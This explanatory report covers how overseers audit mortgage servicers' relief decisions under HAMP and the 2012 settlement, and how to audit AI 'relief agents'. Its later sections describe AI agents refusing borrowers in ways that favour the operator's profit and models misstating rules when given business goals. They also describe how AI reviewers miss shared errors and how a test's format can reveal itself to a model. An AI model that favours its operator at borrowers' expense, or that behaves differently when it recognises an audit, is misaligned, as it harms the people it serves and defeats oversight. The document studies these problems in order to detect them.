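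A sample of 100 case files gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Two errors in 100 files suggest a rate of 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent. If it were at the bottom of that range, only 2.5 percent of such samples would contain two or more errors, and if it were at the top, only 2.5 percent would contain two or fewer. Among 10,000 borrowers, that range means between 24 and 704 wrongful removals.

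More than 115,000 borrowers had fallen out of HAMP at Ocwen by then. If the rate from that one quarter applied to all of them, Ocwen would have wrongly removed between 280 and 8,100 people. Treasury could not tell from its sample whether there had been a few hundred clerical slips or a major, widespread failure, so the sample did not support the claim that the problem was limited.

Very small samples can be informative when the result is extreme. Treasury tested only two files at Select Portfolio Servicing for a reporting error and found it in both. If the files were chosen at random, the true error rate was probably at least 16 percent. At JPMorgan, all 25 borrowers in one sample did not get a notice that they could lower their payments, which puts the rate at 86 percent or more.

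As a rule of thumb, if *n* random files contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. In the first half of 2016 Treasury found no wrongful refusals at Ocwen, after finding more in 2015 than in 2014. SIGTARP said this might be an improvement, but that only a larger sample could show whether it was real. At 150 files a quarter, two quarters without errors suggest a rate below about 1 percent. That is decent evidence that Ocwen wrongly refused few people, at least according to its own files, though 1 percent of a large servicer's applicants is still a lot of people.

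### Adding the quarters together

Treasury could have learned much more by combining the files from the four quarters SIGTARP covered, in which the reviewers read 400 removals at each servicer. The last column below gives the plausible range of true error rates for each result, calculated as for the two errors in 100.

| Servicer | Wrongful removals in 400 files | Error rate | Plausible true rate |
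|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 15 | 3.75% | 2.1% to 6.1% |
| Ocwen | 9 | 2.25% | 1.0% to 4.2% |
| Nationstar | 8 | 2.0% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| Bank of America, CitiMortgage and JPMorgan (each) | 1 | 0.25% | Up to 1.4% |
| Select Portfolio Servicing | 0 | 0% | Up to 0.9% |

Partway through the year, Treasury lowered the pass mark for removals from 5 percent to 2 percent, and Wells Fargo's whole range lies above the new mark. The table also separates two groups of servicers that could easily be confused on the results of a single quarter. A servicer with a true rate of 2 percent has a 13 percent chance of a clean quarter, but only about one chance in 3,000 of four clean quarters in a row.

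Given these results, the reviewers should have expected about two errors in Ocwen's next 100 files if nothing had changed since the previous year, and in mid-2016 they found two. Those two errors alone were weak evidence of anything, but together with the earlier nine they were consistent with a fault that nobody had fixed.

Treasury continued to judge each quarter separately. In its 2021 evaluation, SIGTARP found that when a sample of, for example, 25 loans contained one to three violations, Treasury would conclude that the problem was not systemic, even if it had appeared before. The servicer NewRez wrongly removed one borrower in the first quarter of 2019, one in the third, two in the fourth, and one each in the first and third quarters of 2020. If Treasury read 25 loans in each of the seven quarters from the start of 2019 through the third quarter of 2020, these six errors amount to 3.4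 percent of the loans sampled, and the true error rate was probably at least 1.3 percent.

Combining quarters works only if the error rate stays fairly steady. In the second look, Nationstar's results rose from 0 percent in the third quarter of 2014 to 1.5, 6.9 and then 9.5 percent. The average, about 4.5 percent, would have hidden how badly the results were worsening. An overseer should look at the trend as well as the total, and start a new count whenever the operator changes its process.

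### The settlement's pass marks

The $25 billion National Mortgage Settlement of 2012 led to another set of tests. A court-appointed monitor, Joseph Smith, used 29 tests, and later four more, to check whether the servicers met 304 standards. A servicer failed the test for incorrect modification denials if more than 5 percent of the sampled denials were wrong. For wrongful foreclosure sales, the limit was 1 percent.

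The samples were larger than Treasury's. Monitor of the National Mortgage Settlement's *Continued Oversight* (2014) describes a design with 95 percent confidence, an expected error rate of 5 percent and a margin of error of 2 points. The standard formula for the sample size is:

*n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456*

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The required sample is somewhat smaller when the servicer has only a few thousand cases. The servicer's internal reviewers did the first round of testing, and the monitor's accountants then retested part of it.

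With samples of that size, the monitor could tell a servicer with a 2 percent error rate from one with 8 percent. But a servicer could still pass while harming many people. In 2016 Bank of America was deciding about 3,100 HAMP applications a month, and over the life of the program it had refused 79 percent of applicants. At that rate it would refuse about 7,350 people a quarter. If 5 percent of those refusals were wrong, the bank would pass the settlement's test while wrongly refusing about 370 people a quarter, or nearly 1,500 a year.

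Most of the wrongly refused borrowers would never learn of the error. Ocwen's later court judgment extended the settlement's tests to all of its loans. The attached *Enforcement Terms* (2014) required Ocwen to repair any material harm to borrowers whom the testing identified. It had to look for other harmed borrowers only if its error rate exceeded the limit by so much that the monitor considered the error widespread. In the Bank of America example, a sample of about 430 files would include some 20 of the wrongly refused borrowers. The other 350 would get nothing because the servicer had passed the test.

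The test also did not count an income calculation as wrong if it was off by 5 percent or less, a margin that Treasury's reviewers used too. An error that small can decide the case for a borrower near the limit. A borrower who pays $1,300 a month on an income of $4,000 has a ratio of 32.5 percent. If the servicer puts income at $4,195, less than 5 percent too high, the ratio falls just below 31 percent and the borrower fails HAMP's main test. The reviewers would record no income error, although they might catch the mistake under another question, such as whether the servicer had judged eligibility correctly.

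The 1 percent error limit for foreclosure sales covered less than it seems to. The reviewers asked whether the borrower was in default, whether the company had the right to foreclose, and whether a trial modification, a recent offer or bankruptcy protected the borrower. They did not ask whether the servicer had earlier refused a modification by mistake, so a foreclosure caused by such a refusal would not count as wrongful.

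Treasury and the settlement monitor could reach very different results. In its second look for the second quarter of 2014, Treasury faulted 15.2 percent of the CitiMortgage loans it reviewed. For the same quarter, the Monitor of the National Mortgage Settlement reported no failed tests at Citi or at any other servicer he could report on. Both results may be correct. Treasury counted refusals it could not verify and included borrowers who had never received a formal refusal, and the reviewers probably read different loans. But an investor who saw only the monitor's result would have had no reason to worry about Citi's refusals.

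The published scorecards made such comparisons harder because they gave an error rate only when a servicer failed. They show that Bank of America had a 14.65 percent error rate on a test of how promptly it told borrowers about missing documents, but they list its result for incorrect denials only as a pass, which could mean any rate from zero to 5 percent. Failures were rare by the second half of 2014, when five servicers had one among them, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Nationwide Settlement Monitor* (2015).

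A pass also doesn't show who gains from the errors that remain. Two servicers that each get 4 percent of their refusals wrong would receive the same result, even if one made its mistakes at random and the other made all of them on loans where refusal earns it more. The denial test also sampled only refusals, so it found no wrongful approvals to compare with the wrongful refusals.

### The case for tolerances and small samples

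Reading files takes a lot of work. In the first half of 2014, 335 professionals spent about 100,640 hours on the monitor's work on six servicers, roughly what 100 people working full time would do in six months. Those hours covered far more than refusals, but a refusal is one of the slower things to check because the reviewer has to recalculate the income and rerun the NPV test.

Honest servicers also make mistakes. A very good one that gets one refusal in 200 wrong has a 53 percent chance of at least one error in a sample of 150, and a 95 percent chance over four such samples. If any error meant failure, nearly every servicer would fail every year, and the results would not distinguish careful servicers from careless ones. Even with a 5 percent limit, a servicer just under it can fail by chance. With the settlement's minimum sample of 100 files, a servicer whose true error rate is 4 percent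 would exceed the limit about one time in five.

These are good reasons to use a pass mark when rating the servicer as a whole, but not when deciding whether to look for other victims. A wrongly refused borrower is no better off because the servicer wrongly refused fewer than 5 percent of people. The overseer can allow for honest mistakes when setting the penalty and still require the servicer to find and correct them.

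The overseer could also keep its workload manageable by starting with 100 refusals and reading another 300 only if it finds a wrongful one. A servicer with an error rate of 0.2 percent would trigger the larger sample in about 18 percent of quarters, so the overseer would read an average of 154 files there per quarter. At an error rate of 2 percent, the average would be 360. Most of the extra reading would then take place at the servicers that needed it. SIGTARP recommended something close to this, and Treasury's reviewers were already on site with the files.

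### When an agent has made the decisions

An overseer of a relief agent can have a second AI system check whether the decision in every file was right, instead of relying on a sample. Even if checking a mortgage file cost a hundred times as much as simulating and scoring a KnownLieBench conversation, reviewing 10,000 refusals would cost about $12,000.

Rereading every file removes sampling uncertainty but not the reviewer's errors. A model's answers can also change for trivial reasons, as they did when Priest reworded complaints. If a second run reversed 3 percent of decisions by chance, the overseer would see 300 reversals among 10,000 refusals, more than the 200 wrongful denials that a 2 percent error rate would produce. The overseer should run each file several times and send those with mixed results to a person. Those borrowers have a reasonable complaint in any case, because their relief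 depended partly on chance.

An agent is also more likely than a human workforce to repeat an error across files. If one of Ocwen's employees credited a payment to the wrong account, the next employee might well have done it correctly. If an agent treats a seasonal worker's winter pay as a full year's income, it will probably do the same to most other seasonal workers until someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools. After confirming one error, the overseer should therefore search for every file with the same feature rather than start by assuming the error is "not systemic".

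Random samples can miss a fault of this kind when it affects a small group. If one applicant in 1,000 has seasonal income, a random sample of 100 files has only about a 10 percent chance of including one, even if the agent gets every such case wrong. The overseer can improve its chances by sorting the files into groups, such as seasonal workers, the self-employed and people on disability pay, and reading some from each. But it can sort only by features it has thought of, so it still needs a random sample to look for faults it didn't anticipate.

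The harder problem is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent. In KnownLieBench, many of the models knew the rules and misstated them only once they had a business goal. This suggests that a reviewer built on the same model, but without the operator's prompt, could probably catch many of the errors that the prompt had caused. It would be much less likely to catch errors that came from the model misunderstanding the rule, because it would share the misunderstanding.

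A reviewer built on a different model should help, but the choice of model can greatly change the result. Of the two models that checked Priest's rewritten complaints, one flagged more than three times as many problems as the other. An overseer who used only one could have concluded that problems were rare or fairly common, depending on the model.

An AI reviewer that shares an agent's blind spot could distort an audit. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent has refused 10,000 borrowers, 200 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongful denials are scattered mistakes, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those. The other half come from a misreading of seasonal pay that the reviewer shares, so it catches only 10 percent of them. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct refusals.

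| Files | AI reviewer flags | AI reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scattered wrongful denials | 80 | 20 |
| 100 wrongful denials over seasonal pay | 10 | 90 |
| 9,800 correct refusals | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 |

People read the 580 flagged files and confirm 90 wrongful denials. The audit reports an error rate of 0.9 percent when the true rate is 2 percent, and it describes almost all of the errors as scattered. It misses more than half of the people the agent has wronged, but it looks more convincing than a sample of 100 because it covers every file.

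The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the files the AI reviewer passed. Of those 9,420 files, 110 are wrongful denials, or about 1.2 percent. A sample of 300 has a 97 percent chance of including at least one wrongful denial and would contain three or four on average, most of them involving seasonal pay. As with appeals, the readers should decide from the original documents before they see what either system concluded.

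## Testing whether decisions and errors favour the operator

An operator with a low error rate may still make most of its mistakes where it profits from them. A pattern is self-serving if decisions or errors favour the operator more often than neutral mistakes would. An overseer can look for this pattern by checking whom the errors favour, comparing operators, and examining how each decision relates to what the operator earned from it. The HAMP record shows how each of these checks can mislead. When an AI agent made the decision, the overseer can also rerun the same case with the profit removed.

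### Which way the errors fall

Suppose that 40 percent of applicants are eligible and that neutral mistakes strike every file equally often. A mistake on an eligible file is a wrongful denial, and a mistake on an ineligible file is a wrongful approval, so about 40 percent of the errors should be wrongful denials. An overseer who finds 30 errors in a random sample of all decisions should expect about 12. If there are 22, the chance of a result at least that lopsided is:

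*P = Σ C(30, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6³⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 22 to 30, ≈ 0.00022*

Here *C(30, k)* is the number of ways to pick *k* errors out of 30. Neutral mistakes would produce this result about once in 4,500 audits.

The answer depends on the share of applicants who are eligible. If it were 60 percent, 22 or more wrongful denials would occur by chance in about one in 11 audits, so that result would be weak evidence that errors favour the operator. The overseer should therefore estimate the share from its own reading of the sample. Bank of America said in 2015 that about two-thirds of the applications it reviewed could not qualify under the government programs' rules, National Mortgage News reported. That figure makes a high refusal rate look reasonable, but it also makes a large majority of wrongful denials among the errors harder to attribute to chance.

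The assumption that mistakes are equally likely in every file is much weaker. Suppose the rule has five conditions and an honest agent misjudges each of them 1 percent of the time, in either direction. An eligible borrower must pass all five, so the agent has five chances to refuse that borrower by mistake and does so 4.9 percent of the time. A borrower who fails one condition is wrongly approved only if the agent misjudges that condition and no other, which happens about 1 percent of the time. If 40 percent of applicants are eligible, 77 percent of the errors will be wrongful denials, or about 23 in 30, so the 22 that looked so damning are about what this honest agent would produce.

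Causes other than profit also tilt errors toward refusal. A lost pay slip usually leads to a refusal and rarely to an approval. A servicer's fear of having to repay HAMP money after a wrong approval has the same effect.

A better version of the test divides the errors by what the operator stood to gain. Diop and Zheng's finding that servicers modified more of the loans with high fees suggests a natural dividing line. Suppose the 30 errors fall like this:

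| Loans on which the operator earns more from | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 1 |
| Modification | 6 | 7 |

The five-condition problem and the lost pay slips should affect both rows about equally. If the operator's gain made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 190 audits. The comparison assumes that the two groups contain similar shares of eligible borrowers. Loans with high fees tend to be riskier, so the overseer has to check that assumption.

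The overseer cannot run this test by reading only refusals, because every error it finds will be a wrongful denial, whether the operator is biased, careless or unlucky. Treasury's "second look" came close to this design, because it covered only loans without a permanent modification. Reading 100 refusals and 100 approvals is better, but the overseer must then weight the two groups by how many decisions of each kind the operator made. The overseer also needs to read many files, about 1,500 to find 30 errors at an error rate of 2 percent.

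In its income checks, the U.S. Treasury had reviewers recalculate each borrower's income and compare it with the servicer's figure. In the second quarter of 2015, the two differed by more than 5 percent in 6 percent of Bank of America's files. The checks could have shown whether the servicer's figures tended to be too high or too low, but Treasury published the rate without that information. Even that would not have shown who gained, because an income figure that is too high can make a borrower fail the 31 percent test, while one that is too low can make the loan fail the NPV test. To find out who gained, the overseer has to decide the case again with the correct income.

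### One refusal rate, several denominators

An overseer with several operators can compare them, and the obvious figure to compare is the share of applicants each one refuses. That figure caused a public argument in the summer of 2015, when SIGTARP criticized the largest HAMP servicers for their refusal rates. The Real Deal's *Banks reject 72% of applicants under HAMP program* (2015) lists SIGTARP's rates for four banks. U.S. Treasury's *HAMP Application Activity by Servicer* (2015) contains the servicers' own counts of approvals and refusals, which give quite different results:

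| Servicer | SIGTARP's rate | Refusals as a share of requests processed, program to July 2015 | The same share, July 2015 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CitiMortgage | 87% | 67% | 90% |
| JPMorgan | 84% | 75% | 87% |
| Bank of America | 80% | 59% | 93% |
| Wells Fargo | 60% | 71% | 85% |

Bank of America has the lowest rate of the four in one column and the highest in another. Differences in counting, described in Treasury's notes, are part of the reason. The cumulative count includes trials that servicers approved before June 2010 but leaves out refusals from that period, because the records were incomplete. This lowers the cumulative rate, especially for a servicer that approved many early trials. From 2014, some servicers also counted every request for a modification, including those that did not meet HAMP's basic conditions, which would raise the rate. Treasury did not check any of these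 figures separately.

The banks disputed SIGTARP's analysis. Citi said it had consistently approved about half of *complete* applications, representing nearly 100,000 HAMP loans. If that is literally true, Citi received about 200,000 complete applications, roughly a third of the 585,000 requests in Treasury's count. So Citi's refusal rate could be 87, 67 or 50 percent, and each figure might be correct for a different set of applications.

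Citi had a reasonable point, because a servicer can't approve someone who never sends proof of income. But Citi also decided which applications were complete, and the CFPB later penalized it for asking borrowers for documents they didn't need to send. If a borrower gave up after such a request, the application would stay incomplete and wouldn't count as a refusal in Citi's preferred rate. An operator can therefore improve that rate by classifying more applications as incomplete.

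### Similar loans at different servicers

Dividing by all the loans a servicer handles, rather than only by applications, avoids much of this trouble, because the loan of a borrower whom the servicer discouraged from applying still counts as unmodified. *Policy Intervention in Debt Renegotiation* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2012) uses this method with monthly records that the OCC collects from large banks. The records covered more than 34 million mortgages, about 64 percent of the US total, and the researchers could use about 23 million of them, from July 2008 to June 2012.

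The sixteen servicing companies in the data had different customers, so the researchers estimated how likely each company was to modify a loan after adjusting for the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate, who owned the loan, and its location. Large differences remained. Servicers made permanent HAMP modifications to between about 0.04 and 0.6 percent of loans a quarter. Between 25 and 75 percent of trial modifications became permanent, depending on the servicer. A few large servicers offered modifications at about half the rate of the others.

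Servicers that modified fewer loans before HAMP also modified fewer under it. Agarwal and colleagues split the companies by how often they had modified loans before the program, and the more active half made about twice as many permanent HAMP modifications from similar loans. The gap persisted when they compared loans within the same zip codes in California and Florida. If the less active servicers, which handled three-quarters of the loans, had matched the others, the program would have produced about 70 percent more permanent modifications. By the end of 2012, there would have been more than 700,000 extra modifications and up to 380,000 fewer foreclosures.

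Those numbers are large, but they don't show that the slow servicers refused people for profit. Agarwal and colleagues think the cause was more likely organizational. Rating agency reports showed that the more active servicers had more staff, fewer loans per employee and more hours of training. They also answered the telephone faster and dropped fewer calls. When they refused a borrower, they were more likely to cite an objective reason, such as failure to qualify or a missed trial payment. At the less active servicers, the main reason for refusal was an incomplete application.

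HAMP also offered its bonuses to both groups, and some servicers responded strongly. This counts against the idea that the pay made every servicer refuse relief. It is weaker evidence about any one company, because servicers' funding costs and fees differed. The evidence on staffing comes from at most sixteen companies, and the researchers do not list borrowers' incomes among their controls.

Capability and motive are also hard to separate over a longer period. A servicer that earns late fees while files wait has less reason to hire people to clear them. A staff shortage may then be the real reason for this year's refusals and still be a result of the incentive. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly what held the slow servicers back. An overseer should therefore use a gap between operators to decide where to look first.

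Comparisons between servicers could become more informative when they use relief agents. If two servicers use the same supplier's agent on similar loans and one refuses twice as many people, a shortage of trained staff explains less of the gap than it would if staff made the decisions. The most likely causes are then differences in the prompts, the document lists and the rules for passing a file to a person. The supplier may be able to see the gap before any overseer does, since it handles both companies' logs.

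### What GAO found in the reasons for refusal

The Government Accountability Office's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2014) compares the reasons that eight large servicers gave for about 3 million refusals up to March 2013. The servicers differed by as much as 40 percentage points in the share of refusals they attributed to incomplete requests. They differed by 22 points in the share for declined offers or withdrawn requests, and by 14 points in the share for borrowers who were not about to default.

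Written policy allowed all three differences. Each servicer decided how long to keep an incomplete file open and used its own standard for imminent default. The category for withdrawn requests was especially unreliable because servicers had to record some of their own mistakes as the borrower's choice. If a borrower missed a trial payment and the servicer then found that the payment it had set was wrong by 10 percent or more, it had to offer a new trial and record the old one as "offer not accepted by borrower/request withdrawn".

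Treasury objected that servicers had different borrowers and used the codes differently, and that many relevant facts were missing from its data. GAO accepted part of this. It had not tested the differences for statistical significance or adjusted them for borrowers' circumstances, because only about 11 percent of the refusals had NPV test data. But it replied that a servicer's efforts affect whether a borrower completes an application, so a simple comparison could still help Treasury choose what to inspect.

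GAO's work on redefault, where the data were better, supports both comparing servicers and adjusting the comparison. After GAO adjusted for borrowers, loans and neighbourhoods, one servicer's redefault rate fell by more than half, while another's rose. Unadjusted rates would have made the first servicer look worse because it had riskier borrowers, and made the second look better. But differences between servicers remained after the adjustment, and they would have been missed without a comparison.

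The comparison did lead to some changes. According to GAO, in 2015 Treasury reviewed why particular servicers used certain reasons so often and began checking the accuracy of the stated reasons every quarter at the largest servicers. The reviews also contributed to Treasury's decision to introduce a version of HAMP that required less paperwork. An overseer can make changes like these in response to a gap between operators without knowing anyone's motive.

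### Whether refusals follow the operator's gain

A stronger test looks inside one operator's decisions. Among borrowers who are alike in everything that should matter, the operator's earnings should make no difference to who gets relief. The overseer can estimate this with a regression, a calculation that separates the influence of several facts on one outcome:

*Chance of refusal = a + b × G + c × X*

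*G* is 1 if the operator earns more by refusing and 0 if it earns more by modifying. *X* stands for the facts that bear on eligibility, and *a* is the chance of refusal when *G* and *X* are both zero. *c* measures how much the chance of refusal changes with the eligibility facts, and *b* measures how much it changes with the operator's gain among borrowers with the same eligibility facts. If decisions don't depend on the gain, *b* should be close to zero. The overseer could also enter *G* in dollars to see whether refusals become more likely as the gain grows.

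This test works even where no answer is clearly right. Take 800 borrowers who are still paying but say they will soon default. A reader working for the overseer, who does not know the decisions or the fees, sorts them by how strong the evidence of a coming default is. The results, which are invented, might be:

| Evidence of coming default | What earns the operator more | Borrowers | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
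| Weaker | Refusal | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Weaker | Modification | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Stronger | Refusal | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Stronger | Modification | 300 | 30 (10%) |

Without sorting cases by evidence, the operator refused 35 percent of borrowers when refusal paid more and 15 percent when modification did. That 20-point gap exaggerates the effect, because the profitable refusals were mostly cases with weaker evidence. Within each level of evidence, the gap is 10 points, which matches the regression estimate of *b*, with a range of error from about 3 to 17 points. The overseer may not be able to call any single refusal wrong, but 400 borrowers had a worse chance of relief where it paid the operator less.

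The result depends on how well the reader did the sorting. If the reader overlooked something that affects the risk of default and is also associated with low fees, *b* will include its effect. A more serious mistake is to adjust for facts that the operator produced. For example, if an agent closes more files as incomplete when refusal is profitable, an overseer who studies only complete applications has removed those borrowers, and *b* may fall to zero. The same can happen if *X* includes the operator's income figure or the agent's own assessment of hardship. In a study by So, models with a profit objective rated the risk in an identical document as less severe. An overseer who adjusted for that rating would be treating part of the bias as a fact about the case.

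The facts in *X* should therefore come from the borrowers' receipts and original papers. HAMP's records could not have supported the test for most refusals, because only 11 percent of them came with NPV data. Those refusals mostly involved borrowers who had got far enough through the process for someone to run the NPV calculation. Servicers had the most room to choose in the other refusals.

Agarwal and colleagues matched a random 1 percent of HAMP applications to their loan records by hand, then compared borrowers who had just passed the NPV test with very similar borrowers who had just failed it. Those who just passed and received a permanent modification were 12 percentage points less likely to lose their homes within a year, and 28 points less likely within three years. An overseer can roughly estimate from this that if an operator wrongly refuses 100 people near the passing line, about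 28 more of them may go through foreclosure within three years.

That method assumes that servicers could not choose which side of zero a borrower's result fell on. Agarwal and colleagues say that servicers had no discretion over the test's inputs. That claim is too strong, because the discount premium was optional and SIGTARP found errors in the inputs. An overseer can check the assumption by comparing the number of results just below zero with the number just above it. If an operator has many more just below, mainly on loans where refusal is profitable, someone or something may be adjusting the figures.

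### Running a live case again

A regression compares different people, so some unseen difference between them could always explain the result. With a relief agent, the overseer can instead compare two decisions on the same borrower's case. It restores the file as the agent saw it, changes one detail and has the agent decide again. Tests before deployment do the same with invented files. Live cases also include real borrowers' untidy paperwork and any notes the agent has built up, and the operator could not have prepared the agent for these cases.

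There are two useful things to change. The overseer can replace the operator's instructions with neutral ones and leave the file alone. Or it can keep the instructions and alter only the profit, for instance by changing the servicing fee in the loan record so that modification pays more. Suppose it does both with the 400 borrowers in the last example for whom refusal paid more:

| Version of the 400 cases | Refused |
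|---|---|
| Original decisions | 140 |
| Run again with nothing changed | 138 |
| Only the fee changed, so that modification pays more | 102 |
| Only the operator's instructions replaced | 100 |

Changing the fee prevents 36 refusals, even though the borrowers are the same. Replacing the operator's instructions has almost the same effect, so the instructions probably cause the agent to consider the fee. If only replacing the instructions had prevented refusals, the instructions would more likely have made the agent stricter in general. If neither change had prevented refusals, the cause could be the agent's training or a loan feature that tends to accompany the fee, such as type or location. The overseer could test those features next by changing them.

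The run with nothing changed is essential because it shows how much of the change in decisions is due to chance. It also shows whether the overseer has restored the cases properly. If the unchanged run had produced 90 refusals, something would be missing from the restored cases. The overseer should rerun approvals as well as refusals, because some refusals will turn into approvals by chance, and an overseer who reran only refusals could mistake that for the effect of removing the profit.

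The researcher So used this kind of comparison on invented documents. A further 1,800 trials in five industries, including healthcare and investment management, suggest that the effect of a profit objective was not limited to manufacturing. With that objective, answers that dismissed a risk became 12.0 percentage points more common overall, a larger effect than in the main experiment.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of tests for demographic bias, reports that the form of an audit can affect a model's decisions about as much as the bias it is meant to measure. In its experiments, models scored applicants, decided on them or ranked them. Some experiments used profiles identical except for the name, while others varied the profiles so that no single prompt looked like an audit. An overseer testing a relief agent should therefore keep the format of the live decision and show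 the agent one version of a case at a time, because asking it to compare two copies of a file with different fees would reveal the purpose of the test.

### What access a rerun needs, and whom it misses

The overseer needs more than the model and the borrower's papers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) concludes the same about AI systems that set prices, where the same model may keep prices competitive in one deployment and raise them in another. It recommends logging the model version, the prompt, the system's memory, everything the system observed, its recommendation, the method of choosing among possible answers, and any human override.

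For a relief agent, "everything the system observed" includes what each tool returned at the time. If the agent looked up a house value in March, a rerun in October has to give it the March figure. The overseer also needs an isolated copy of the servicing system, so that the rerun can't mail a letter or cancel someone's trial. The record of overrides matters because employees may have changed the agent's proposals. If the agent recommended relief and an employee refused it, rerunning the agent will not explain the refusal, so the overseer should run the regression on the employees' changes.

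Conversations are harder to rerun than decisions because a borrower's replies depend on what the agent says. Suppose the live agent told a borrower that a repayment plan was the quickest option, and the borrower stopped asking about a modification. If the agent said something different in a rerun with neutral instructions, the borrower's recorded replies might no longer fit. The overseer would then have to simulate new replies, and couldn't be sure the borrower would have given them.

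Reruns also miss borrowers who left no file. A borrower may hang up after being told that relief is unlikely, or may never receive an application. An operator that puts off its least profitable borrowers this way could still treat every applicant fairly. The overseer has to start from a list of all delinquent loans, as Treasury's reviewers partly did, and compare who applied with what the operator would have earned from each loan. If few borrowers apply on the loans where modification pays least, the next step is to telephone some of those who didn't. Files that the agent has left open need a similar check, since they contain no refusal to rerun.

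### Pattern, cause and intent

The direction of errors and the regression can show that decisions favour the operator more often than chance would explain. Rerunning cases with only the instructions or the operator's profit changed can show a cause, if the decisions change as well. None of these tests can show intent, meaning that someone at the operator wanted the result or knowingly let it continue.

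One pattern can have several causes. The study of pricing agents notes that the same average price can come from a stable high price or from sellers repeatedly undercutting each other. Similarly, a relief agent that refuses more borrowers on low-fee loans might be responding to the fee, to a target for quick closures, or to a type of pay slip common among those borrowers, and each would need a different fix from the operator.

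Evidence of intent has to come from people and their records, as it did from Bank of America's former employees. An AI agent can't testify about meetings it didn't attend, but the operator's choices still leave evidence. An overseer can ask who wrote the instruction to close files quickly, which versions of the agent the operator rejected, and what the operator knew about those versions' refusals. The strongest evidence may be how the operator responded once someone noticed the pattern, because an operator that saw the results in the last table and kept the prompt would have trouble claiming they were accidental.

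A regulator should be able to protect borrowers without proving intent, though it needs that proof to bring a fraud case and perhaps to justify the heaviest penalties. The slow servicers that Agarwal and colleagues studied may have had no bad motive, yet hundreds of thousands of households probably missed out on relief because of them. A clear pattern of decisions or errors that favour the operator is enough reason to pause foreclosures in the affected group, have people decide those cases again and make the operator explain the difference. Proof of what causes the pattern is enough to order a change to the prompt or the agent. The regulator or investor can write both steps into its rules in advance, so that an operator can't delay them by arguing about its intent.

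## Keeping the operator from shaping the audit

A regression or a rerun is reliable only if its input files are, and the operator usually supplies them. An operator that also chooses the auditor, picks the sample or interprets the rule could pass the audit without treating borrowers any better. Two large reviews of mortgage servicers had this problem. In one, an employee warned the authorities about the servicer's own testers. In the other, servicers paid consultants about $2 billion for a review that regulators mostly abandoned.

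### Ocwen's internal review group

Joseph Smith, the monitor of the National Mortgage Settlement, relied on an internal review group at each servicer for the first round of tests. Each group was supposed to select and test loan files independently of management. Its members knew the servicer's systems, but the servicer also paid them.

In May 2014 an Ocwen employee contacted a member of the settlement's monitoring committee, which represented 15 states and two federal departments, and alleged serious deficiencies in the work of Ocwen's internal review group. According to National Mortgage News' *Mortgage Monitor Launches Investigation of Ocwen*, the employee said the group was not independent and was not choosing random samples properly. The monitor's team read thousands of documents and interviewed nine people at Ocwen. MortgageOrb's *Monitor Finds More Problems At Mortgage Servicer Ocwen*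 reports that someone may have improperly influenced which loan files the group put forward. The monitor decided he could not rely on the group's work and had McGladrey, an outside accounting firm, retest the measures most at risk.

McGladrey retested nine measures for the first quarter of 2014. Eight of them produced error rates, which Smith (2015), in *Ocwen Compliance Update*, set beside the group's own:

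| Measure | Limit | Ocwen's group | McGladrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling borrowers in time about missing documents | 5% | 3.73% | 11.86% |
| Wrongly denying a modification | 5% | 2.65% | 2.85% |
| Deciding on a modification in time | 10% | 8.17% | 8.04% |
| Collecting documents for a short sale in time | 5% | 1.85% | 2.98% |
| Foreclosing in error | 1% | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Charging a fee to apply for relief | 1% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
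| Giving timely notice before buying insurance at the borrower's expense | 5% | 0.92% | 1.65% |
| Ending that insurance and refunding premiums in time | 5% | 6.03% | 4.85% |

Ocwen's group reported that the servicer passed the test on missing-document notices when about one in eight of those notices was wrong. If both testers had read 300 random files, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 1,000 comparisons. These errors matter because a borrower who doesn't know a document is missing can't complete the application.

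Most of the other results agreed. On insurance refunds, the group had reported a failure, while McGladrey found a pass by a single loan. Including the second quarter, there are twelve pairs of error rates, and the group's figure was lower than McGladrey's in six, higher in four and the same in two. If someone had steered every sample in Ocwen's favour, the differences should have been more lopsided. The retest therefore points to one serious failure in the group's testing but is weak evidence of general falsification.

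Agreement between two testers is weaker evidence when both use the same records. Ocwen's misdated letters affected seven of the settlement's tests, including those on missing documents and timely decisions. An outside firm that relied on those dates could reach the same wrong results.

Ocwen traced the late letters to a queue where applications waited for property valuations. It eliminated the queue, hired about 175 people and introduced a daily report on overdue letters. It also agreed to look for every borrower affected from December 2013 to March 2015, although the monitor had not found that the failure was widespread. These steps address the late letters but don't explain why the internal group missed them.

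By August 2015 Ocwen had replaced the executive who ran the group, and the monitor accepted the group as independent and competent enough. Smith (2015), in *An Update on Ocwen's Compliance*, reported that Ocwen had failed four measures in the second half of 2014. Ocwen also failed a test of its denial notices and had to mail corrected ones in May 2016. In *Monitor's Update on Ocwen's Compliance*, Smith explains that he kept a hold on foreclosures until July so that borrowers who received them had time to appeal.

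### What the monitor changed

In December 2014, the Monitor of the National Mortgage Settlement reported that he had tightened his checks on the review groups at all six servicers. The most useful change was probably that his accountants now received each group's sample of files, and the full list of loans it was drawn from, before testing began. Previously, they had learned which files a group had sampled only after it finished testing them.

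Suppose a random sample of 300 files contains 36 errors, or 12 percent. A servicer could meet a 5 percent limit by replacing just 21 of the bad files with good ones. Accountants who already have the list of sampled files can spot the replacements, but they can't detect a sample that was slanted from the start, so it is safer for the overseer to draw the sample. The overseer picks the file numbers only after the operator has sent a numbered list of every decision.

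The monitor also set up an anonymous hotline for the groups' staff. One employee had exposed Ocwen's problem by going to the authorities. A relief agent leaves fewer employees able to notice a problem, so the supplier's staff and the engineers who tune the agent need a similar hotline.

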